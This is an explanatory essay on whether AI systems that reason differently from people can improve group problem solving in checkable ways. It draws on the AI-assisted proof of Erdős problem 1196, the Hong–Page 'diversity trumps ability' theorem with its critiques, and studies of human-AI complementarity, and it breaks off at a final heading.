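# Can AI That Reasons Differently from People Improve Problem Solving in Ways People Can Check?

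## What does it mean for a machine to think differently from people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems solve a growing range of problems in mathematics, science and office work, often in ways a person would not. Several fields study whether that difference is useful. Economists and psychologists examine why diverse groups sometimes outperform groups of similar people. Computer scientists run experiments in which people and AI systems work on the same task. Logicians and mathematicians develop ways to confirm an answer without retracing the steps that led to it.

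### Erdős problem 1196

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the OpenAI language model GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt and received a proof of a conjecture from 1966. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026), Price knew nothing about the problem's history.

The conjecture is number 1196 in an online collection of problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes are one example. Each number n in such a set has the weight 1/(n log n). Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of the set is at least x, the sum of the weights can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman had proved the best bound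 before 2026, about 1.399.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, present a cleaned-up version of the new method. It starts with a large number and repeatedly divides by a randomly chosen factor until it reaches 1. Each number in the resulting chain divides the one before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one number from any chain. If a collection of chains has total weight M, and the chains passing through each number n have a combined weight of at least 1/(n log n), then the sum of 1/(n log n) over any primitive set is at most M. The size of M depends on how the factors are chosen. Much of the earlier work in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, so 12 led to 4, then 2, then 1. The new proof chooses randomly among prime and prime-power factors, so 12 goes to 4 about 44% of the time and to 6 or 3 about 28% of the time each.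 This change reduces M to 1 plus a vanishing error.

The formula behind those probabilities was well known in neighbouring parts of mathematics, but nobody had thought to use it on this problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one of the paper's eight authors, told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Tao also thought the problem was perhaps easier than its reputation suggested, so any conclusion about the model's depth should be cautious. Lichtman called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it to see what it meant. Yet Physics World reported that Lichtman also thought the argument belonged among the perfect proofs that Erdős imagined God keeping in a book. The company Math Inc. later translated a version of the proof into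 Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

This episode raises two questions. The first is whether it helped that the model searched differently from people, or whether any fresh effort would have done as well. The second is how people could tell that the answer was right, since an unusual proposal helps a group only if someone in the group can see that it is better than what they had. Price, the first to face this second question, had only "what looked like a right solution" and sent it to a friend studying mathematics at Cambridge.

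### Heuristics and local optima

Cognitive diversity means differences in how problem solvers represent a problem and search for answers. It is distinct from demographic diversity, such as differences in age or nationality, though the two may go together.

Ana and Tom have four errands. The chemist and the post office are next to each other on the high street, and the garden centre and the tyre shop are next to each other at a retail park. Home, the high street and the retail park are each 4 kilometres from the other two. The value function, V, measures how good each candidate solution is; here, a shorter round trip has a higher V. A heuristic is a rule for moving from one candidate to another, and it may stop before reaching the best one. Ana's heuristic is to swap two consecutive errands and keep the change if the trip gets shorter. Tom swaps two errands that have exactly one other errand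 between them.

They start with chemist, garden centre, tyre shop, post office, which takes 16 kilometres. Ana tries all three swaps her method allows. Two lengthen the trip to 20 kilometres and the third leaves it at 16. She has reached a local optimum, a solution that a given solver cannot improve with their own heuristics even though a better one exists. Tom swaps the garden centre and the post office and gets 12 kilometres, the shortest trip possible. If they had started with chemist, garden centre, post office, tyre shop, at 20 kilometres, Tom could not have improved the route, but Ana would have found the 12-kilometre trip in one step. A third person might have avoided the difficulty by treating the problem from the start as two places to visit instead of four errands.

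Both of them can add up kilometres, so they agree that 12 kilometres is better than 16. This is shared evaluation, the assumption that every group member ranks candidate solutions correctly and in the same way. It is easy to overlook when people can compare distances on a road map. Lu Hong and Scott Page built their well-known model of group problem solving from these same parts.

### Three senses of "alien"

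*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "alien" as a description of AI systems. One refers to goals that diverge from human intentions, which is a topic in AI alignment. The other three directly concern problem solving, and each makes answers hard to check for a different reason.

"Alien" can describe an unusual profile of strengths and weaknesses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that machine intelligence is not directly comparable with human intelligence, and that it is getting harder to know exactly how capable a system is as it overtakes people on more dimensions. Researchers call competence jagged when a system performs well but fails on particular inputs. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes networks whose predictions differed from the correct probabilities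 by less than 0.0003 bits on average over naturally occurring inputs. On inputs the researchers constructed, the same networks misplaced up to a quarter of the total probability.

This matters for checking because people usually judge a colleague by extrapolation. Somebody who can prove a hard theorem can probably prove an easy one, and a good record on last month's cases is some evidence about next month's. People can make these inferences because they have long experience of which human abilities tend to go together. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) similarly argues that jaggedness is a problem of failure type as well as failure rate, since people find it hard to work with a system whose mistakes they cannot anticipate.

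A correct answer may mislead about how the system reached it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment that showed this in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Her group gave people and three AI reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule. The solvers had to produce the next grid and state the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong, or one that fitted the examples but missed the concept the puzzle was about. A solver whose rule merely fits the examples may pass every test in the set and fail on the next puzzle. The models are from 2025 and the gap has probably changed since, but a model can still pass a test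 designed for people without using the concept it was meant to test.

"Alien" can also refer to ideas that people were unlikely to have but can understand once somebody states them. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for research directions that fit existing knowledge but are "cognitively unavailable", meaning that the people now working in a field are unlikely to think of them. This depends on who those people are and what they have worked on, so an idea that is unlikely to occur to one community can be ordinary to another. The paper adds that such ideas may look obvious in hindsight. Problem 1196 fits this description well, as do older examples that needed no modern AI. In 1986, for instance, Don Swanson connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had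 linked fish oil to the disease (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*).

People can check an overlooked idea with the ordinary methods of their field, but they have no quick way to decide which odd ideas are worth checking. Specialists normally rely on their sense of what looks promising, which is what led them to overlook the idea in the first place. In an interview with Tao on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, compared language models to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who spent years trying out relationships between planetary orbits, musical notes and geometric solids. Most of them were worthless, but Kepler could test each one against Tycho Brahe's observations. Without such data, a machine that produces many strange proposals may waste more of its users' time than it saves.

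In the strongest sense, thinking differently means using concepts that people may be unable to form at all. Pierucci and colleagues propose that a language model could contain a distinction that researchers can locate, measure and manipulate without being able to say what it stands for. Whether today's models contain any such concepts is an open question. If they do, people could still test a prediction based on one, provided the prediction was in ordinary terms, but they could not check the reasons for it because nobody could state them.

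### Finding, checking and understanding

Tao distinguishes proof generation, verification and digestion, and applied the distinction to problem 1196 in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. AI tools made generation and verification extremely fast. Digestion, Tao's term for working the argument into a coherent account and relating it to past results and future directions, remained slow and needed expert attention. The same distinction applies outside mathematics, between finding an answer, checking it and understanding it.

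Checking a solution can take far less work than finding one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of a maze. If an AI system reports only that a way through exists, a person has to solve the maze to confirm it. If the system also highlights a path, the person can check it in seconds by tracing it. If the path crosses a wall, the person knows that it fails, but not whether another path works.

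*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) argues that when people could confirm a proof only by reading it, they came to understand it as a by-product, whereas an exact checker can confirm a proof without anyone understanding it. The paper cites a solution to an Olympiad problem by AlphaGeometry, a geometry-solving program. The solution has more than a hundred steps, many of which the program's makers called "extremely tedious to a human reader".

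### Recognising an answer and combining judgements

Psychologists who study groups say that tasks like the maze have high demonstrability. *The more the merrier?* defines a problem this way if group members who failed to solve it are still likely to recognise a correct solution when another member proposes one. On such problems "truth wins", meaning that one member who finds the solution is enough to convince the whole group.

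The standard example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. Most people choose A, or A and 4. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* reports success rates of around 9% for people working alone and 70% for groups in discussion; two other studies found 9% alone and 50% in groups, and 20% alone and 63% in groups. The largest of these gains is too big to come only from groups recognizing a correct answer that one member already had. If each member has an independent 9% chance of solving the task, a group needs thirteen people before its chance of including at least one solver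 passes 70%. Discussion groups are normally much smaller, so members must also have worked out the answer together.

In other tasks, people cannot show each other which answer is right. In an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, two people saw a pair of brief displays and had to decide which contained a patch of higher contrast. When they disagreed, neither could prove the other wrong, so they could only combine their judgements. In *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds*, Migdał, Raczaszek-Leonardi and colleagues (2011) calculated how much various ways of combining judgements would gain. They measured skill by how steeply a person's share of correct answers rises as the contrast grows. By their formula, nine equally skilled people who vote reach about two and a half times the steepness of one of them, provided their errors are independent. Two people who vote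 gain nothing, because a coin toss settles every disagreement and the pair performs at the average of its members. A person and an AI system that only voted would also perform at their average, which is below the better of the two whenever they differ in skill. The pairs in the experiment did gain when their members had similar skill, and in the model that best explained this, they tell each other how sure they are.

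An AI system that reasons in unusual ways is therefore easier to use on demonstrable problems. Somebody who traces the system's suggested paths through a maze can keep the good ones and discard the bad, and Fok and Weld point out that this can help even if the system is less accurate overall than the person. When judgements can only be combined, a weak contributor's errors go into the result along with its insights. Demonstrability also depends on shared concepts. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, studies of group problem solving suggest that the right answer prevails when members share a conceptual system that lets them show conclusively whether an answer is right or wrong. An overlooked idea meets this condition once somebody explains it, unless it relies on a concept that people cannot form.

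### Complementarity

Complementarity means that a human-AI combination does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls this synergy and gives it as two conditions. Let X be the correct answer, H the person's answer, A the AI's answer and F the final joint answer. Then

Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

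*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that when there are more than two options, a person and an AI may together settle on an answer that neither first proposed.

Many experiments test only whether people do better with an AI system than without it, which is much easier than doing better than the system alone. Suppose a person gets 60 cases out of 100 right and an AI system gets 90. With the system's advice, the person gets 85. That is a large improvement for the person, but it is still five fewer than the system gets alone. A person who copied every answer from the system would improve by 30 cases without contributing anything.

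Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and the few studies that tested the AI alone may not be typical. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the review, and the researchers audited samples of 30 papers at each step. Still, an earlier review by the same team found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies, mostly of older kinds of AI.

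Complementary strengths do not guarantee that people and AI will do better together than either would alone. King credits AI systems with superhuman search and tireless calculation, and human scientists with tacit experimental knowledge and a better sense of which questions are important, but somebody still has to divide the work so that each side uses its strengths. In the primitive-sets paper, the model produced the initial proof for problem 1196 in an autonomous run, and people contributed a good deal to understanding it. For a new, shorter proof of a related conjecture, Alexeev and colleagues report that people contributed the idea of the downward chain and suggested two of the lemmas, and GPT-5.4 Pro assisted with the rest. Nobody measured how far either side would have got alone.

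## How can weaker but different problem solvers beat the best ones?

Suppose an organisation wants to hire twenty people to solve a hard problem, and it tests 1,000 applicants, who score between 60% and 90%. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) ask whether it should hire the twenty highest scorers or twenty applicants picked at random, and they give conditions under which the random twenty do better. Page's explanation, in University of Michigan's *Random groups solve problems better than select groups*, is that the best solvers "tend to take similar approaches". They therefore get stuck in the same places, while members of a random group get stuck in different places and can help each other out.

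Hong and Page support this claim with a theorem and a computer simulation. The two differ in important ways but share the same basic model.

### The model

The model starts with a set of possible solutions, such as possible designs for a petrol engine, and a value function V, such as fuel efficiency. Each solver has a heuristic and a perspective, which is Hong and Page's term for how the solver represents the solutions. Two engineers may both try the design next to the current one, but if one orders the designs by weight and the other by cost, they will try different designs. Solvers can therefore be cognitively diverse in their perspectives, heuristics or both.

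For the theorem, Hong and Page combine perspective and heuristic into a single function, φ. If a solver starts from solution x, then φ(x) is the solution at which the search stops. Every solver obeys two rules:

V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) and φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).

Under the first rule, a solver never makes a solution worse. Under the second, a solver who starts again from their own answer gets no further. A solver's ability is the average value of their stopping points, weighted by the probability ν(x) of starting at each x:

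E(V; φ, ν) = Σ V(φ(x)) ν(x).

A group can work by relay. The first member searches until stuck, the second continues from there, and so on. After the last member's turn, the first tries again, and the group stops when nobody can improve the solution. The final solution is therefore a local optimum for every member. This is why Ana and Tom together could improve errand routes that one of them was stuck on.

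### A four-state example

Romaniega criticises the theorem in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) but also gives a small example of how it works. The example has four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Solver 1 can move from a to b and from c to d. Solver 2 can move only from b to c, and solver 3 only from a to b. All four starting points are equally likely. The table gives the value that each solver or relay group reaches.

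| Group | From a | From b | From c | From d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Solver 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.6875 |
| Solver 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.6875 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.8125 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but solvers 2 and 3 together do better on average because solver 3 can move from a to b and solver 2 can then move from b to c. Adding copies of solver 1 does not help, because the first copy always stops at b or d and the others are stuck there too. Romaniega writes that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform solver 1 in this example, but solvers 2 and 3 do outperform it by average score, the measure in the theorem. They do worse when starting from c, because solver 1 reaches the best solution from there while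 they stay at c.

Working together, solvers 1 and 2 always reach d. From a, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 moves to c, and solver 1 moves to d. Solvers 1 and 3 also differ from each other, but as a pair they score no more than solver 1 alone, because solver 1 can also make solver 3's only move and both get stuck at b.

Solvers 2 and 3 have the same score, so a test of individual ability would not help anyone choose between them. But solver 2 adds 0.25 when paired with solver 1, while solver 3 adds nothing. If the organisation already employed solver 3, choosing the partner with the higher test score would be a mistake. Solver 1 scores higher than solver 2, but solver 3 reaches only 0.75 with solver 1, compared with 0.8125 with solver 2.

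### The theorem and its proof

Hong and Page's theorem generalises this example. It needs the following assumptions:

- The number of solutions is finite, and exactly one of them, x*, has the highest value, which is 1.
- Every solver obeys the two rules above.
- All solvers face the same probabilities of starting at each solution, and none of these probabilities is zero.
- The problem is difficult: for every solver, there is at least one starting point from which that solver does not reach x*.
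- The solvers are diverse: for every solution other than x*, at least one of the available solvers can move from it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
- No two solutions have the same value.

Hong and Page did not list the last assumption. The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem fails without it. If b and c had the same value, one solver could move from b to c and another from c back to b, and the group would make no progress.

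The theorem compares two groups of solvers that come from random draws. Each draw can produce any available solver, even one already drawn, so a group may contain several copies of the same solver. The conclusion is that, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that a group of N₁ solvers drawn at random scores higher than the group of the N₁ individually best solvers from a separate random draw of N.

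The proof has four steps. The four-state example can illustrate them, with each solver having a one-in-three chance of coming up in each draw.

1. A large random group almost always finds the best solution. Let m be the probability of drawing the least likely solver. For any solution short of x*, each draw has at least an m chance of producing someone who can move from it. The probability that all n members are stuck there is therefore at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Since there are finitely many solutions, the chance that the group can get stuck at any of them also shrinks to zero. In the example, about 96.5% of random groups of ten reach d from every starting point.

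2. The best members of a large enough pool are all copies of one solver. As N grows, the share of the pool made up of the single best solver settles at that solver's probability in each draw. Out of 100 draws in the example, about 33 produce solver 1, so the best ten are almost certainly ten copies of solver 1.

3. Copies add nothing. By the second rule, a copy that starts where the previous one stopped stays there. Ten copies of solver 1 therefore score 0.75, the same as one. Because the problem is difficult, the best solver's score is always below 1.

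4. It remains to choose the numbers. N₁ must be large enough for the random group to score closer to 1 than the best solver does. N must then be large enough for the best solver to appear at least N₁ times in the pool.

The theorem establishes that suitable group and pool sizes exist, and they may be large compared with the number of distinct solvers. Thompson illustrates the proof with six distinct solvers, a random group of fifty and a pool of 10,000. The random group is also unlikely to consist only of weaker solvers. In the four-state example, 98% of random groups of ten include solver 1. Thompson and Romaniega both argue that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Hong and Page acknowledge that the top group consists of identical copies only because this version of the theorem is finite, and write that in a more general version the best solvers become similar but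 need not be identical.

### Two thousand points on a ring

In the simulation, the members of the top group differ from one another, and the groups are a realistic size. Hong and Page placed 2,000 solutions on a ring and gave each one a random value between 0 and 100, independently of its neighbours. Each solver's heuristic is an ordered list of three different step sizes from 1 to 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.

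A solver with the heuristic (1, 4, 11) first checks the point one step clockwise and moves there if that point has a higher value. It then does the same with the point four steps ahead of its current position, then eleven, then one again, and stops when three checks in a row fail. Each solver's score is the average value of its stopping points over all 2,000 starting points. Hong and Page ranked all the solvers, formed one group from the ten best and another from ten picked at random, and had each group search by relay.

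In the one run that they report in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 as individuals and the ten random solvers 85.6. As groups, the order reversed: the ten best scored 93.2 and the random ten 94.7. Averages over 50 trials showed the same pattern:

| Group size | Largest step | Best solvers | Random solvers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 1.97 |
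| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 2.56 |

When the groups have twenty members, the group of the best solvers is more varied, and the gap shrinks by about half. Allowing step sizes up to 20 gives 6,840 possible solvers and increases the random group's advantage. The differences are small but consistent. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment on 1,000 random rings with groups of nine. The best solvers averaged 92.53 and the random solvers 94.82, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. However, the random group began with only a small disadvantage in individual ability, since even the worst solver was only three points behind the best.

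Grim and colleagues also list the nine best heuristics on several rings, and the lists show why the best solvers do badly as a group. On the first ring, the nine use only five step sizes between them: 2, 4, 5, 6 and 12. All nine include 4 and 12, and four of them are the same three numbers, 4, 5 and 12, in different orders. Order affects where a solver ends up from a given start, but two solvers with the same three step sizes get stuck at the same points. In a relay, they are almost as redundant as the copies in the theorem.

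A rough calculation shows that groups with more step sizes get stuck at fewer points. A group gets stuck at a point if that point has a higher value than every point its members can check from there. Because the values are independent, a group with s different step sizes gets stuck at about one point in every s + 1. One solver with three step sizes gets stuck at about 500 of the 2,000 points, a group with five at about 333, and a group with all twelve at about 154.

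Random groups usually have nearly all of the step sizes. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that a random group of ten has all twelve in nearly half of cases. Counting the possible draws gives 46%, with another 41% of groups missing just one step size and 13% missing two or more. (Reijula and Kuorikoski give 13% as the share missing more than two, which is too high.)

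Coverage of the step sizes explains the result better than Hong and Page's measure of diversity. They counted the positions in which two heuristics differ, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different even though they get stuck at the same points. In this model, picking members at random is an easy way to get good coverage, but Grim and colleagues found that groups built to cover as many step sizes as possible did significantly better than random groups.

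The simulation does not satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions, so it counts as separate evidence. No solver can look more than twelve steps ahead, so the roughly 154 points that stop a group with all twelve step sizes also stop every other possible solver. Only one of those points is the best solution, which is why the random groups score about 95 instead of 100. All the solvers on the ring also share the same perspective. Hong and Page mention similar results from another set of experiments, in which the solvers had the same heuristics but different perspectives.

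### Relay and tournament

A group can also search by tournament. All the members start from the same solution and search at the same time, and the best solution any of them finds becomes everyone's starting point in the next round. Like a relay, a tournament ends only when all the members are stuck.

A relay and a tournament can lead to different results. Suppose the current solution is worth 40, and from there one member can reach a solution worth 60 and another can reach one worth 80. If the first member starts the relay, the second has to continue from 60 and may be unable to improve on it. A tournament would continue from 80. But the tournament does worse if nobody can improve on the solution worth 80, while the relay can get from the one worth 60 to one worth 100.

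Hong and Page reported that their findings did not seem to depend on which method the group used. Grim and colleagues tried a wider range of problems and found that the method made a considerable difference. Tournaments generally favoured random groups more than relays did, especially when solvers could draw on more than about ten step sizes.

Both methods let members build on what others have found. In the four-state example, solvers 2 and 3 beat solver 1 only because they pass solutions on. If they each worked alone and the group kept the better answer, they would average 0.75, the same as solver 1. Starting from a, solver 3 would reach b, solver 2 would stay at a, and neither would get from b to c.

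Passing solutions from person to person is not always better than working independently. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, used simulations and experiments to compare people who worked on a solution one after another with people who worked independently and kept the best answer. The better method depended on how complex the problem was and on one aspect of the individuals' skill, how much freedom they had in changing a solution.

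### Where a partner adds value

Romaniega gives a shorter proof of the theorem that needs only two distinct solvers. Because the problem is difficult, the best solver stops short of x* from at least one starting point. Because the solvers are diverse, another solver can improve on the solution where it stopped. If the best solver goes first and this second solver continues, the pair does better than the best solver alone from that starting point. The pair does at least as well from every other starting point, since neither solver ever makes a solution worse. The pair's average is therefore higher than the best solver's.

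The partner in this proof only needs to make progress at a point where the best solver is stuck, and may be worse at everything else. Solver 2 can make only one move, from b to c. On its own, that move raises the average by 0.0625, from the starting points' average of 0.625. When solver 2 works with solver 1, the same move raises the average by 0.25, four times as much, because solver 1 can first get from a to b and then continue from c to d.

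Hong and Page conclude that a person's value to a group depends on how the other members think, perhaps more than on how well the person does alone. So the useful test of a possible partner is to give them the problems the group is already stuck on. The same applies to an AI system. Its average score on a set of problems shows how it compares with people, but two systems with equal scores can differ in what they add to a group as much as solvers 2 and 3 do. The model was useful on Erdős problem 1196 because it tried a step that specialists had overlooked, and its average performance on other problems would have been a poor guide to whether it would do so.

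A simpler model gives a similar result without relays or copies. Geller and Misiurewicz's *Ability and Diversity of Skills* represents a problem by the set of skills that would allow progress on it, so a problem is easier if more skills would work. Suppose there are twenty skills. In one pair of solvers, both have the same two skills, and each skill has a 70% chance of working when it applies. In another pair, each solver has two skills that the other lacks, and each skill has a 50% chance of working when it applies. On the hardest problems, where only one of the twenty skills can help, the stronger pair succeed 9.1% of the time on average and the more varied pair 10%. On the easiest problems, where any of the skills can help, the stronger pair succeed 99% of the time and the more varied pair 94%.

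Geller and Misiurewicz conclude that both ability and diversity improve a team's chances. In their model, making any member more able always helps. Diversity can compensate for lower ability, but how much depends on the problem.

### One value function for everyone

All members of Hong and Page's groups have the same, correct value function. Romaniega lists this shared evaluation first among the theorem's assumptions. On the ring, a solver who checks a point learns its exact value. In the four-state example, solver 1 could never have moved from b to c, but once solver 2 has done so, solver 1 can see that c is better and continue from there without knowing how solver 2 found it.

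If solver 1 had wrongly believed that b was better than c, it could have rejected the move that made solver 2 useful. Hong and Page's model also leaves out communication, and they point out that people with different perspectives may have trouble understanding each other's solutions. They suggest that firms may want to hire people with similar perspectives but different heuristics. That would make proposals easier to understand, but it would rule out the partners who represent the problem most differently.

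## Which criticisms of the diversity result succeed, and what do they imply for AI?

Grim and colleagues document that people have cited Hong and Page's result to support university diversity requirements, changes to medical practice and the inclusion of ordinary citizens in decisions usually left to experts. In *The Difference* (2007), Page wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". Thompson quoted this line in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014 and argued that Hong and Page's paper does not support the claim. Thompson's objections to the theorem mostly succeed. The simulation has held up better, but its result depends on how much structure the problem has and how the group searches.

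### The missing condition

The theorem as Hong and Page stated it in 2004 is false. Thompson's counterexample has four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. The table shows where each of three solvers stops.

| Solver | From a | From b | From c | From d | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | b | c | d | 2.5 |
| 2 | c | c | c | d | 2.25 |
| 3 | b | b | b | d | 2.25 |

These solvers meet every condition that Hong and Page listed, including the condition that, at every solution except the best, at least one solver can move to another. But the only move from b is to c, and the only move from c is back to b. The three solvers together do no better than solver 1 alone.

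Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that ties like this are harmless. In a passage that Romaniega quotes, Kuehn argues that shoppers indifferent between one more apple and one more orange still reach the cashier, so the theorem only needs a tie-breaking rule. Romaniega answers that such a rule would choose between b and c, but the problem is that neither leads to d.

Each of them is partly right. If the group ranks b above c, solver 2 can no longer move from b to c, because c now counts as a worse solution. No solver can then move from b, so the example no longer meets the diversity condition. A tie-breaking rule therefore makes the theorem true by excluding such cases, but it does not help a group that is in one. Romaniega adds that ties may be common in practice, since people who cannot measure value precisely treat similar options as equal.

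Page replied to Thompson in a 2015 letter to the *Notices*. Grim and colleagues cite the letter as showing that the gap is easy to work around, and they note that Page's 2007 book had already added an assumption sufficient to close it. Thompson's own correction, which assumes that no two solutions have the same value, also preserves the main conclusion.

### How much the theorem proves

Thompson's more serious objection is that the corrected theorem has very little content. Its conditions imply that all the solvers together always find the best solution and that the best solver alone sometimes does not, so it follows immediately that the whole group does better than the best solver. Romaniega proves the theorem in this form, without random draws or copies, and argues that the probability theory in the original only ensures that one group contains everybody it needs and the other contains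 only the best solver, reasoning that would apply equally to coloured stones in a box.

A simple theorem can still correct a common belief. Conor Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a track coach who picks the fastest runners for a relay team. Many people conclude from cases like this that the best team consists of the best individuals, and Hong and Page showed that logic does not guarantee this. Grim and colleagues similarly defend the result as evidence that a group can have properties its members lack.

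This defence supports a claim about what is possible, but managers need to know what is likely. Reijula and Kuorikoski accept the proof but conclude that nobody can responsibly apply it to a real choice between teams, because it establishes only that suitable group sizes exist once the numbers are large enough. Hong and Page's example of an organisation hiring twenty people has this problem. Romaniega points out that the theorem in effect compares the single best applicant with a group large enough to contain everybody needed to beat that applicant. An organisation cannot hire the same person twenty times, so its twenty highest scorers are different people, and the theorem does not apply to them.

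The highest scorers can even be the best possible team. In another of Romaniega's counterexamples, four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One solver can move only from c to d, and the other only from a or b to c. Both average 0.625, and together they always reach d, so no other group can beat them. Hong and Page ruled out such cases by assuming that there is a single best solver. They believed this followed if no two solutions had the same value and all starting points were equally likely, but in the counterexample both conditions hold and two solvers tie for best. The top group in their theorem does badly because all its members are identical, and the theorem does not show that able solvers tend to be alike.

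### Identical copies

Thompson and Romaniega both find it absurd to treat a team of talented people as copies of one person. Thompson writes that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, but ten people probably would not. Romaniega imagines creating 100 copies of Terence Tao to work on a famous open problem. Under the theorem's assumptions, the extra copies would not help. In reality, the 100 mathematicians would divide up the work, and even one would probably do better with more time.

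Hong and Page reply that the copies appear only in the finite version of the theorem. Romaniega also rejects this defence, because the more general version assumes that the best solvers cluster around the top one. This objection succeeds as a criticism of what the theorem implies about people.

This criticism has less force for AI, because people can copy software exactly. A program that always takes the same steps from the same starting point gives the same answer every time it runs. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt may search differently. Suppose that in the four-state example from the previous section, each copy of solver 1 had a 5% chance of finding the move from b to c. Twenty independent copies would have a 64% chance of finding it at least once. If each copy's chance were zero, adding copies wouldn't help, but solver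 2 would still make the move immediately.

More copies of a model can therefore help when the model is unlikely to take the missing step, but not when it would never take it. If a model fails in the same way over many runs on the same problem, that is some evidence that the problem needs a different model, a different method or a person. Copies can also help by working on different parts of the problem. Thompson points out that the theorem does not allow for this, since its solvers all work on the whole problem in turn.

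### Randomness or coverage

Thompson also reran Hong and Page's simulation, which does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the random groups won again with step sizes up to 20. Thompson mainly disputed Hong and Page's explanation, which was that the random groups won because they were more diverse. Hong and Page measured diversity by counting the positions in which two heuristics differ. To show how little the word "diversity" added, Thompson suggested calling the same measure "hostility", so that the simulation would show that hostility trumps ability. Thompson also tested the explanation. If it were right, groups with the highest possible diversity score should do better still, but Thompson built several such groups and each did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that the simulation demonstrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already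 knew from randomised algorithms.

Thompson's published data support another explanation. In one run, the ten best solvers had a total diversity score of 120 out of a possible 135, and a random group of ten had 131. The two groups look similar by this measure, but the ten best solvers had only ten of the twenty step sizes between them, while the random group had nineteen.

A group can also have the maximum score but poor coverage. In the group of ten solvers (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2), any two solvers differ in all three positions, so the group scores the maximum of 135. But it has only ten step sizes, while a random group of ten has sixteen on average. By the rough calculation in the previous section, the maximum-score group would get stuck at about 182 of the 2,000 points and the random group at about 118.

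Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, replied to Thompson in a 2019 paper. Grim and colleagues report his finding that, on some measures of diversity, diverse groups clearly outperform random ones. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, tested a group of this kind. They assigned step sizes to its nine members, repeating as few as possible until all twelve were in use. On the original random rings, this group beat every other group they tried. Thompson was therefore right about Hong and Page's measure, but the benefit comes from covering more step sizes rather than from randomness itself.

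The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Two systems can differ in developer, size and writing style and still fail on the same problems. A better measure of how different they are is how often one makes progress on problems where the other is stuck.

A group that covers all twelve step sizes tries every point within reach before it gives up, which Reijula and Kuorikoski describe as exhaustive search. Thompson remarks that a program that checked all 2,000 points would do better than any group that did not always find the best one. The simulation does not penalize a group for checking more points. If a computer can test every candidate quickly, a diverse group is unnecessary. But when each test takes weeks in a laboratory, the group has to choose which candidates to try, and the simulation does not measure that skill.

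### A theorem in which ability wins

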